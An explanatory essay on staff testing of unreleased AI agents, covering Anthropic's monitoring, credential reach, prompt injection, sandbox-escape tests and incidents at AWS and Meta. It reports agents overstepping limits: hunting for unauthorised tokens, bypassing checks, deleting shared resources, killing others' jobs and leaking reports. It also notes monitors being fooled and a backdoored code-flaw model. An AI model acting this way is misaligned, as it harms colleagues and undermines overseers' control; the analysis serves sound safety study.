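Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview card, explains much of the reasoning behind early staff use. In many of the scenarios it considers, the company would probably detect a model's dangerous actions, and either it could reverse the consequences or the harm would be small compared with the benefit of discovering the model's tendency to act that way. The company also treats staff use as its main protection against evaluation awareness, because employees use the model for real work.

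The general argument for giving staff an agent before its sandbox tests are mature assumes that some serious failures appear only in real use, that employees are the people least harmed by encountering them first, and that the company will notice the failures employees encounter and fix them before release. Each assumption is partly true of Mythos Preview.

### Whether only real use reveals the failures

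Anthropic reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only through monitored internal use. But the underlying tendency had already appeared in training, where Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and widened its access after hitting a block in about 0.2%. Staff had also seen a version of the problem in the previous model, Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company on that model's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use.

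Outside testers have provoked similar behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. The evidence included agents cheating on METR's own challenge tasks and incidents the companies reported.

Staff use showed what these models' forbidden shortcuts looked like in ordinary work and how much damage they could do, though the tendency to take them was already known. Anthropic says it had seen loosely similar behaviour in training but could not tell how it would carry over to real use, and that it did not know how risky the model was when it first gave it to staff.

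Better simulation might have closed part of that gap. Anthropic now builds some of its audits from copies of its real code and recorded staff sessions, including sessions that went wrong. In June it reported that Mythos 5 seemed to have difficulty distinguishing tests that used real sandboxes and company code from real use. That is more encouraging than the comparisons by Ahlqvist and colleagues, in which models usually spotted the re-created coding session. But someone still has to use an agent for real work before there is a session to record.

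The case for early access is weaker when a new snapshot is a small update. The company can first replay recordings of staff using an older, better-understood model, which already cover most of what employees will ask of the new one. The case is stronger after a large jump in ability, when people start delegating work they had never given to an agent and the company knows least about what the agent might do.

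### Whether staff are the right people to go first

Employees know they are using an unfinished version and can usually reach someone who can fix it. They are better placed than a customer to recognise a strange action and understand how it happened.

Staff at an AI company have access that few customers have. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and the development of safeguards. Its risk assessment concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under consideration, including planting flaws in code and corrupting the training data of later models. The model could not manage access controls, but Anthropic says limits on access alone cannot rule out any of these dangers. It rated the overall risk as very low, largely because it had found no sign that the model had persistent harmful goals and expected monitoring to catch much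 of what went wrong.

The premise is therefore reasonable for an employee's test repository but much weaker for the systems that train the next model. A customer who asked the same agent to stop one job could have lost every job their company was running, but could not have affected Anthropic's evaluations.

Anthropic urged its outside partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. The company had learned enough from staff use to give this warning, which benefited the partners. Following the same advice inside Anthropic would presumably have ruled out some of the access that staff had given the model.

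### Whether anyone notices

People notice some failures quickly, as when a researcher's evaluation stops. But confidential material on a web page with an obscure address can stay there for months without anyone reporting it, especially if the model hides its mistake.

In April, Anthropic's main defence against such silent failures was another AI model, Opus 4.6, which read responses from most employees' agents. It read all the responses from the most common agent tools and a sample from the rest. A further check compared a sample of responses with the prompts that produced them. Software then discarded likely false alarms and summarised what remained. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week themselves.

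To test the later stages, Anthropic added five transcripts from a security exercise to a day's traffic, and the software showed researchers four of them. Anthropic also ran the monitor on seven real sessions, chosen because they involved reckless behaviour or a security risk. The version in use when staff first got Mythos Preview flagged six, and a later version flagged five, although the later one did better on most other tests. These samples are too small to give a reliable detection rate, but they show that monitoring can miss clear cases.

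A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system from inside Anthropic. METR says this person could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. It thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would also read their planning.

Monitoring can find failures only in the traffic it covers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, lists a case of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". ai.rud.is (2026), which appears to discuss the same case, notes that Anthropic had no monitoring record to confirm its account of events. According to the blog, the company's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents.

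A similar problem occurred outside staff use. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. The contractors were chatting with models rather than running agents on company accounts, but the episode shows that a company can keep poorer records of its internal traffic than of its customers' traffic.

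### Whether the fix comes before release

The fixes made during the life of Mythos Preview seem to have worked fairly well, since nearly all the significant incidents came from earlier versions of it. There was less improvement from one model to the next. Staff saw Opus 4.6 grab authentication tokens, then saw early versions of Mythos Preview look for credentials, and Mythos 5 got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. The earlier work may still have helped, because each new model has new abilities and its users have new habits. But finding a failure in staff use does not guarantee that the next release will be free of it.

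Contrary to the argument, staff use did not always come first as a separate stage. Some outside pilot users also had early versions of Mythos Preview. Other models have no planned release, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2, which thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Employees who encounter its failures may help make later models safer, but they are not protecting future customers of Model 2, so the company has to justify their use of it by the value of the work and the safety of the arrangement itself.

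### What staff use cannot show

Employees of an AI company are unusual users. They know roughly how agents fail, can often tell when an answer is nonsense, and may rephrase a misunderstood request before it does any harm. Much of their work is programming and research. Agents have spread to lawyers and recruiters at these companies, as OpenAI's figures showed, but even they can ask experts at work for help. An agent's good record with employees is weak evidence that it will work well for a small business owner who gives it a mailbox and a bank login and has never seen an agent make a mistake.

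Staff agents also work mostly with friendly colleagues and harmless documents. Anthropic acknowledges that internal use may be less varied and less adversarial than its other tests, so it may not reveal behaviour that emerges only in strange or extreme situations.

One such danger is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that someone has planted in a web page, file or message. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested it in 129 browser environments containing attacks by professional testers. With its extra safeguards switched off, the model obeyed 29.7% of the planted instructions it saw, compared with 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The safeguards then in use reduced the figure for Mythos 5 to 6.5%, and an updated set reduced it to zero. The attacks were strong and the testers had ten attempts in each environment, so these percentages are not estimates of how often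 attacks would succeed on the open web. But they show that the newer model was much more vulnerable. The card's list of findings from internal monitoring includes no attack of this kind by an outsider, and employees could have used Mythos 5 for weeks without discovering the weakness.

Some failures also need a trigger that staff never supply. In an exercise described by Anthropic, researchers trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit missed this behaviour, and internal use at the time would not have triggered it either, because employees did not work with agents in that way. A new tool that kept notes between sessions could therefore have made a model with a clean record suddenly start causing harm, without any change to the model itself. Anthropic's monitoring did recognise the harmful behaviour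 once it occurred.

Outside users might supply what staff lack, but only if there are enough of them and the company hears about what goes wrong. Anthropic's small pilot of Mythos Preview with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. The partners may have given the model safer work or less access, used it too little to encounter such rare failures, or encountered one without recognising it. In June, Anthropic said it had much less ability to monitor its models at other organisations than inside its own, so the lack of reports from partners is weaker evidence than a lack of reports from staff would have been.

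## What an agent can damage with an employee's access

An agent's reach is everything it could change or disclose with the access it has or can find. This can exceed the scope of the credentials it was given, which is the set of actions and data they permit. Mythos Preview sometimes searched for logins it didn't have, so a list of the permissions its user had granted would have understated what it could do.

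Suppose an agent investigating a failed build starts with a single token that lets it read and edit one code repository. An administrator can look up this scope on a settings page. The repository contains a configuration file where somebody once saved the password to a test database, and a table in that database holds a key to the company's cloud storage. A colleague made the key for the nightly backup, so it can overwrite or delete every backup the company has. The agent is now three steps from the backups and could reach them without breaking into anything, because the password and the key are both valid.

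To work out what an agent can reach, a company has to list what the first credential opens, look there for other credentials, list what those open, and continue until it finds nothing new. The answer changes whenever a colleague saves a password somewhere the agent can read. It also depends on the agent's ability, since a weak model might never notice a key stored in a database. A new snapshot of the model can therefore reach more than the old one with the same login.

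An employee's laptop usually gives an agent much more than one token. The browser is signed in to a dozen services, and an agent that can read the employee's mail can get into many services by having them email a new password.

### The employee's login or a separate one

In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts as the employee, using a session the employee opened. When the agent sends a command to the mail server, the server checks the employee's permissions before carrying it out. The agent can do everything the employee can, including things the employee would never delegate, such as approving a colleague's code. The logs record all of it under the employee's name. If something goes wrong, cancelling the session also locks out the employee.

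Alternatively, the employee can delegate a small part of their access to an agent that has its own account. An engineer might issue a credential that lets the agent read the build logs of one repository until six o'clock. The server can then refuse any other request from the agent, the access logs distinguish the agent from the engineer, and an administrator can disable either account without disabling the other.

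A carefully limited token narrows an agent's permissions, but what the agent can reach also depends on where it runs. On an engineer's own laptop, it may still be able to open the files and sessions the engineer left there.

Someone has to choose the narrower permissions, and people now ask agents to do that too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three near-misses inside the company, all stopped by an automatic check. In one, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control, which would have let the recipient change anything in the cloud account.

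ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a 2025 Okta survey in which 78% of security leaders named access and permissions for "non-human identities" as their main security concern. In research by SailPoint, 39% of respondents said agents at their organisations had accessed systems without authorisation. Both companies sell software for managing identities. SailPoint's figure doesn't show how often unauthorised access happens, but it suggests that the problem is not confined to AI companies.

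### The confused deputy

Giving an agent its own account creates a new problem if that account has more access than the people who give the agent orders. Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that works for other people but has its own authority, and it is confused when it uses that authority for someone who lacks it.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler needed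 its permission and users needed to be able to choose a file, but the system checked the compiler's permission when it should have checked the user's.

An office agent can fail in the same way. A company might set up one agent for a whole department and let it read personnel files so that it can answer managers' questions. An intern then asks it for a summary of the team's salaries. If the file server checks only the agent's account, the intern gets the summary.

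Something similar seems to have happened in Meta's customer support. According to *Whoops*, an article about the company's AI support assistant, hackers got into well-known Instagram accounts by asking the assistant for access. The assistant could change account details for account owners, and it evidently did so for other people too.

The usual remedy is to apply the requester's permissions to the agent. The intern's request carries the intern's credential, and the server refuses to open anything the intern could not have opened alone. This works when it is clear who is asking, but it helps less when an agent working for a manager reads a message from an outsider and does what the message asks, because the agent's request still carries the manager's credential.

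### Misread instructions and mistaken beliefs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user authorised in trying to help with the task. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may obey instructions that an attacker has planted. It may also be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this. The company keeps an internal log of such incidents and has published a few, some in adapted form.

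In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Programmers usually have copies of some branches on their own computers, while the team shares others on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A colleague would probably have asked, since the request did not specify which copies to delete, how old they had to be or whose they were.

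Another user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. The wording was part of the problem, but a wrong guess could not have deleted a colleague's job if the login had let the agent delete only the user's own jobs.

An agent can also understand the instruction but be wrong about the system it is working on. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a private test copy. Anthropic's log includes a case in which an agent attempted migrations on a production database, the one that real users depend on. A migration changes the structure of a database, perhaps by removing a column. Programmers often run migrations on test copies, and the command for the real database can be almost identical.

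Anthropic attributes this incident to overeagerness but does not report whether the agent knew which database it was using. This matters because clearer labels would help only if the agent had confused the two databases.

The same question applies to the largest of the Anthropic near-misses from August. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the small units in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. Claude may have believed that all of this belonged to its own task, or it may have known otherwise and judged the processes to be in the way. Either way, the login permitted the commands, and only the automatic check kept other people's training runs going.

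### Credentials found along the way

Another agent in Anthropic's log ran into a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other tokens that might work. Somebody had presumably issued those tokens for other purposes. An agent that uses one is using access that nobody decided to give it for the task, and the system it logs in to registers only a valid login.

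Agents can also copy credentials to places where other people and agents can use them. In a third logged incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic does not explain why, though a job on the cluster may have needed to fetch code. The token never left the company, but any person or agent able to read it on the cluster could have acted as that engineer until someone cancelled it.

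Several of the published cases began when something failed. The search for tokens followed a login error. In another, a command to deploy new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with the check turned off. In the remaining near-miss from August, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude's fallback was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

### How often models take what lies outside

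Anthropic's test for this behaviour, Siren, gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where something outside the sandbox would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese-language news article, that Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may mention urgency or encourage the model to search, but it never asks the model to leave the sandbox or authorises it to use anything outside. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the first, so the model cannot affect real systems.

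In November 2026, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement for the roughly five months between the releases of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. According to 杨, Siren separates three things: trying to get at something outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authority. The newer models still accessed or tried to access something outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) puts use without authority at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6%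 and 1.6% for the latest models. Pogorelec's figures lie between these two sets and probably count all use, authorised or not.

Every scenario behind these percentages contains both a hole in the sandbox and something useful behind it. Most office tasks contain neither, so the percentages don't measure how likely an employee's agent is to misuse a credential on a given day. 杨 reports that Mythos 5.1 used outside resources without authority in 12.7% of Siren scenarios, whereas Anthropic's card for that model puts some of the unwanted actions that its monitoring found at fewer than 0.01% of completions. One scenario can contain many completions, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. The same card reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a real flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, so the behaviour also occurs when Anthropic hasn't planted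 an opportunity for it.

The test also doesn't measure the amount of damage. It counts a model that reads one harmless file outside the sandbox the same as one that takes an administrator's password. And it doesn't show what a model would do if it were certain the credentials were real. Pogorelec notes that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

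Staff use might also go better than the test, because the models in Siren ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's finished products and received no explanation of the sandbox. When the researchers described the sandbox's limits and told the models to stop and report if they lacked access, attempts to get out of it fell by 68% to 96%. However, an employee who starts an agent on a laptop rarely specifies which of the laptop's passwords the agent may not use.

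### Orders from strangers

An agent can also do damage when it has interpreted the user's request correctly, has accurate information about the system and uses only the access it was meant to have. A language model receives the user's request, web pages and emails as one long run of text. The software can label each part, but the model still has to determine which parts are instructions to follow. Prompt injection works because the model can treat text planted in a web page or email as one of those instructions.

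A stranger might send an employee an email asking any assistant that reads it to forward the latest contract. The stranger has no access to the contract, but the agent does, through the employee. If the agent complies, it becomes a confused deputy even when its access is no wider than the employee's, because it uses that access on the stranger's behalf.

How often such attacks succeed depends on the model and the effort behind the attack. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each on several agents, as of July 2026. Without additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest Claude models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Each company's automatic checks lowered the rate, to zero for the Claude models and 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used their own simple browser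 connection, so the results don't reflect the protections in the companies' browser products.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and they were new to all the tested models. An attacker who adapts to the model they are attacking can do much better, as the professional testers did against Mythos 5 with its extra safeguards switched off. Staff who use an unreleased model have some protection from such adaptation because outsiders cannot practise on it. But an attack written for an earlier version may still work on the new one, and a stranger can send it to an employee's mailbox without knowing that an agent reads it.

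### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data by prompt injection only if the agent reads text the attacker can influence, has access to private data, and can send information somewhere the attacker can see. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In an example from Anthropic, a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to an outside address "for validation". This theft fails if the agent never reads files from outside, cannot read the passwords, or has no connection to the outside world.

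Each ability looks harmless when somebody grants it, and different people may grant them at different times. An employee might connect an agent to the company's documents in March and allow it to browse the web in April. Web access exposes the agent to untrusted text and also gives it a way to send data out, since a request for a web page can carry information to the site's owner. A mailbox provides all three abilities, because it contains private messages, anybody can write to it, and the agent can reply.

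Blocking an agent from sending data out prevents only theft. If the agent reads hostile text and can delete files, it may still delete them on an attacker's instructions. An agent can also leak data without an attacker. The report that nearly went to a public code-sharing site is an example, and it required only private data and a way to send it out. It is often impossible to tell from the command alone whether it will cause a leak, because sending code to a server is routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if the repository is public. Anthropic's automatic check therefore now covers where the code will end up.

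### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's response.

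According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required for such changes. Employees described a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in a post called *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In an earlier statement quoted by The Decoder,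 Amazon said only that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the second failure was internal.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80% of employees to use the tool weekly.

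Both accounts describe an operator with too much access and an agent that used it. In its post, Amazon explains why the deletion was possible but does not mention the agent's reported decision to delete and recreate the environment. An engineer with the same access could have done the same thing, but most would have hesitated to delete a live system just to change it. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems. The requirement makes sense on either account, since it would help with a reckless agent as well as a careless engineer. Amazon was already selling Kiro at the time, so this was not a clear case of dogfooding, but an unreleased agent with the same access could have done at least as much damage.

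### Meta's incident of March 2026

The Meta incident needed much less access. The Information first reported it, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that only the engineer should have seen the answer.

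The answer was also wrong. An employee followed it, which made sensitive company and user data accessible to employees who had no permission to see it. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge, and more than two according to ITPro. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, as a person might have. A notice in the footer identified it as a bot, and the employee's reply on the thread showed that they knew it was one. In Meta's view, the employee could have prevented the incident by knowing better or checking further. The company also says that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta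 Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that an employee told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the incident's severity.

Meta's defence is right about the last step, since the agent did not change any permissions. But the agent gave wrong advice to somebody who could act on it, and posted it before the engineer could read it and perhaps spot the mistake. Clayton described the tool as running in "a secure development environment", which gave no protection here because the damage went through a colleague. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". A company that estimates an agent's reach from its credentials alone will miss that an agent able to post on a forum can influence every system the forum's readers control.

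### Two questions about any harm

These cases range from a deleted branch to exposed user data. Before a company decides what an early agent may access, it needs to compare them, mainly by whether anyone can undo the effect and whether the effect stays within the tester's own account. The table includes Summer Yue's mailbox trial, although it is unclear how much mail was lost.

| | Stays within the tester's own account | Affects other people's systems or data |
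|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it | Yue's emails, if they were still in the trash | Branches deleted from the server, if a colleague had copies; the uploaded token, if the engineer cancelled it before anyone used it; the AWS environment; the administrator role (stopped) |
| Nobody can fully undo it | Yue's emails, if the agent had deleted them for good | User data exposed at Meta, if anyone read it; the report bound for a public site (stopped); the training jobs (stopped); migrations on the production database (attempted) |

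Several of these classifications depend on the circumstances. Anthropic treats the deletion of shared branches as irreversible, which is a sensible assumption for an automatic check that has no information about who has copies, but a programmer who still has the branch can restore it in a minute. A backup might restore the production database, but not the entries customers made after that backup. AWS restored its environment, but could not undo the 13 hours its customers lost. Many services keep deleted material for only a few weeks, so a mistake that nobody notices can become permanent.

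Nearly all the cases are in the right-hand column, but this does not mean that most mistakes affect other people. Companies investigate mistakes that harm colleagues or customers, but people rarely file an incident report when an agent ruins its user's own draft.

Anthropic uses a single scale of harm, from 0 to 10, that combines whether an effect can be reversed and whether it stays inside the tester's account. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single score makes it easier to rank thousands of sessions, but it doesn't show what a company should do about them. Backups and delayed deletion make more effects reversible, while narrower credentials keep more of them inside the tester's account. Neither replaces the other, because a backup can't help once a stranger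 has read a document, and an agent with access to only one mailbox can still empty it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) keeps part of this distinction by making separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use.

The left-hand column also covers less than it appears to. An engineer's scratch files may matter to nobody else, but a mailbox contains other people's messages, so an agent that loses or forwards them affects more than its user's account.

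## People affected by the test who never agreed to it

Suppose an engineer at an AI company volunteers to let an unreleased agent manage a work mailbox that goes back ten years. The engineer has agreed to the test, but the other people who wrote to the mailbox or are mentioned in it have not. At 40 messages per working day and 220 working days a year, the mailbox holds 88,000 messages. If one message in 50 came from somebody who had never written before, 1,760 people have written to it. It also contains information about people who never wrote to it. A recruiter forwarded the CVs of twelve job applicants, a manager explained why a colleague was on sick leave, and the engineer's sister wrote about her husband's debts. These figures are invented, but most old mailboxes contain information about people like these.

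The engineer can accept the risk of losing a week's mail or sending something embarrassing, but can't accept on an applicant's behalf the risk of exposing their CV to a stranger, because the applicant would bear the harm.

The employer runs the mail system and may use much of what is in it for its business, whether or not the engineer volunteers. But its right to use the information depends partly on how it got it. For example, a customer may have sent a design under a confidentiality agreement that allows only one use. In *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*, Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026) imagine an internal tool that gives an intern a list of acquisition targets from old board minutes, a use in which the listed companies would also have had no say.

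An engineer can connect a mailbox with a single click, but that agreement is not permission for everything in it. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, lists emails and meeting minutes among the places where an agent can expose people who have nothing to do with its task. It also warns organisations against shifting all responsibility for an agent to its user. The user has some responsibility, but the organisation that chose the agent must still meet its own.

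### Whether staff can refuse

European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely to what their employer proposes. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), consent is invalid if people feel compelled to give it or would suffer for refusing. Employees can therefore consent only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences. The board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, reached the same conclusion in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, which also covers freelancers. It added that leaving a default setting unchanged does not generally count as consent. This matters for agents because a new snapshot can appear in a tool that an employee already uses.

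Both documents concern an employer's use of personal data, and many of their examples involve monitoring. Testing a product is different, and staff at an AI company may be eager to do it. But the person asking for volunteers may also decide on their promotions. If management sets a usage target, as Amazon reportedly did for its coding agent, a refusal will show in the usage figures.

The EDPB gives an example in which employees can refuse. A film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks everyone who sits there for consent, since they may appear in the background. Those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. In an agent test, the employer could similarly let staff who decline keep using the released version, with no effect on their workload or appraisal. But the employer in the example asks even people who would appear only in the background. A volunteer's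 correspondents are in a similar position in an agent test, and nobody can offer them a comparable alternative.

Meta's recent attempt to collect training data from its staff shows how limited a choice can be in practice. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' computer use rather than testing an agent. According to RTÉ, the software captured mouse movements, keystrokes and periodic screenshots on US employees' laptops across hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn and Slack. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that staff could not opt out at first, and that more than 1,800 later signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request a permanent exclusion, although Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought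 Meta unlikely to grant every request.

Pausing the recording could protect an employee who was typing a password, but not a colleague whose Slack message was on the employee's screen during a screenshot. The colleague could not know whether the recording was on.

If the account is private, the employer has no right of its own to the data. The test then depends on the employee's permission, which is least reliable when an employer asks for it. It also exposes relatives, doctors and landlords, who may not even know where the employee works. EU data-protection law exempts purely personal activities, so it probably does not cover an employee who tries an agent on private mail at home for private reasons. The exemption would not cover an employer that collects the transcripts to improve its product. The Article 29 Working Party advised employers not to monitor personal files and communications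 at all. Companies could apply the same rule to agent tests, but they would have to enforce it on the laptop, where a browser is often signed in to both work and private accounts.

### Colleagues who do not know about the test

People cannot refuse to take part in a test they don't know about. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, colleagues reportedly mistook agents for people. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026) relays what Sulaiman Ghori, then an engineer at the company, said on the *Relentless* podcast. xAI was building "human emulators", agents meant to do anything an office worker does with a screen, keyboard and mouse, and listed some of them on its organisation chart. Ghori said that several times somebody sent a message asking whether a person who reported to him was out that day, when the "person" was an agent.

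The story comes from one engineer, Ghori, who left the company days after the interview. eWeek cites no second witness or internal document. Even if Ghori remembered correctly, it is unclear how many people made the mistake, what they had already told the agents, or whether anyone meant to mislead them. Somebody may have forgotten to label the entries on the chart.

The confusion would matter even if it were accidental. People may tell a colleague about an illness or a quarrel with a manager, but leave it out of a message to an experimental program whose transcripts engineers read. They may also check a program's answers more carefully than a colleague's. Labeling the agent on the chart and in every message would let people decide what to share and what to check, and takes almost no effort. A label doesn't guarantee that they will be careful, since the employee who followed an agent's bad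 advice in Meta's Sev 1 incident knew it came from a bot.

### What data-protection law requires before a test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which in a staff test is normally the employer. If an American company tests an agent on the mailbox of an employee in San Francisco, a message from a friend in Berlin does not by itself bring the test under the GDPR. The regulation would apply if the company's Dublin office had 50 employees connect their work mail to a new snapshot of the agent.

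The office can begin by asking whether the test uses personal data in a new way. Spain's AEPD gives the example of an agent that takes over travel bookings from an administrator. If the agent uses the same services in the same way, the organisation may be using the data just as before and need no new justification. The Dublin office can't rely on this for the whole test, because it also wants to find out how the snapshot fails, and nobody had that purpose when the messages arrived. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first authority in Europe to publish such elaborate guidance on agents. The guidance covers organisations that use agents but expressly excludes the development of the models behind them, and a company that tests its own agent is both using an agent and developing its model.

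The office needs a lawful basis for any new use. Its employees' consent is a doubtful basis and would not cover outsiders. The most likely alternative is legitimate interest, which requires the office to identify its interest, show that the test is necessary for it, and check that the interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. Finding dangerous faults before customers do is a serious interest, but necessity is harder to show if the office could learn the same thing from a mailbox of invented messages.

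Some data needs more than a lawful basis. The GDPR prohibits using information about health, religion or trade-union membership unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The message about a colleague's sick leave could therefore be a problem even if the rest of the test is lawful. The office would have to find an exception or keep such messages away from the agent.

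The new purpose must also be compatible with the one for which the company collected the data, unless the people concerned consent or a law provides for the new use. The GDPR lists factors to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. A customer who reported a bug in the company's mail agent would probably expect engineers to test a fix with the report, but an applicant who sent a CV in 2017 would hardly expect it to be used to test an agent. According to the AEPD, the company must tell people about a further purpose before using their data for it. A line under the engineers' email signatures could inform current correspondents, but it would not reach the applicant.

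Under the principle of data minimisation, the office may use only the data it needs for its purpose. The AEPD gives the example of a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could ask the organiser about that one employee rather than download the list and read everybody's name. For mail, the office could give the agent three months of messages about software builds instead of ten years of messages on every subject.

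Minimisation can make a test less realistic, and Summer Yue's trial gives companies a reason to want a large mailbox. But testing what happens when the context fills up requires a lot of text, which doesn't have to be sensitive. Automatic build notices could fill the context as well as job applications could.

If the test is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the office must carry out a data protection impact assessment before the test starts. This is a written analysis of what could happen to the people affected and how to prevent it. The AEPD does not think that every use of an agent requires one, but it advises organisations to review an existing assessment when they add an agent. There is a strong case for an assessment here, because the test involves fifty old mailboxes, an agent that can send mail and a model with unknown faults. If the office cannot reduce a high risk enough,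 it must consult the data protection authority before starting the test.

### Keeping transcripts and training on them

An agent's transcript includes what the agent read. If it opened the twelve CVs, their contents may now be in a log as well as in the mailbox, and deleting the original email will not remove them from the log. The applicants can ask the company to give them access to their data or delete it, and the AEPD expects organisations to build agents and logs that make this possible. The company therefore has to be able to find an applicant's data in its transcripts.

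The AEPD counts logs as a protection because they let an organisation trace what an agent did. Anthropic found its January incident only because it still had old transcripts to search. Deleting them after a week would have protected some people's privacy, but the outsiders affected might never have learned what had happened. But the AEPD also warns that logs can become excessive surveillance of the agent's users, or a store of personal data that somebody later uses to adjust a model. A fixed deletion date and a short list of people with access would reduce these risks while leaving investigators time to work.

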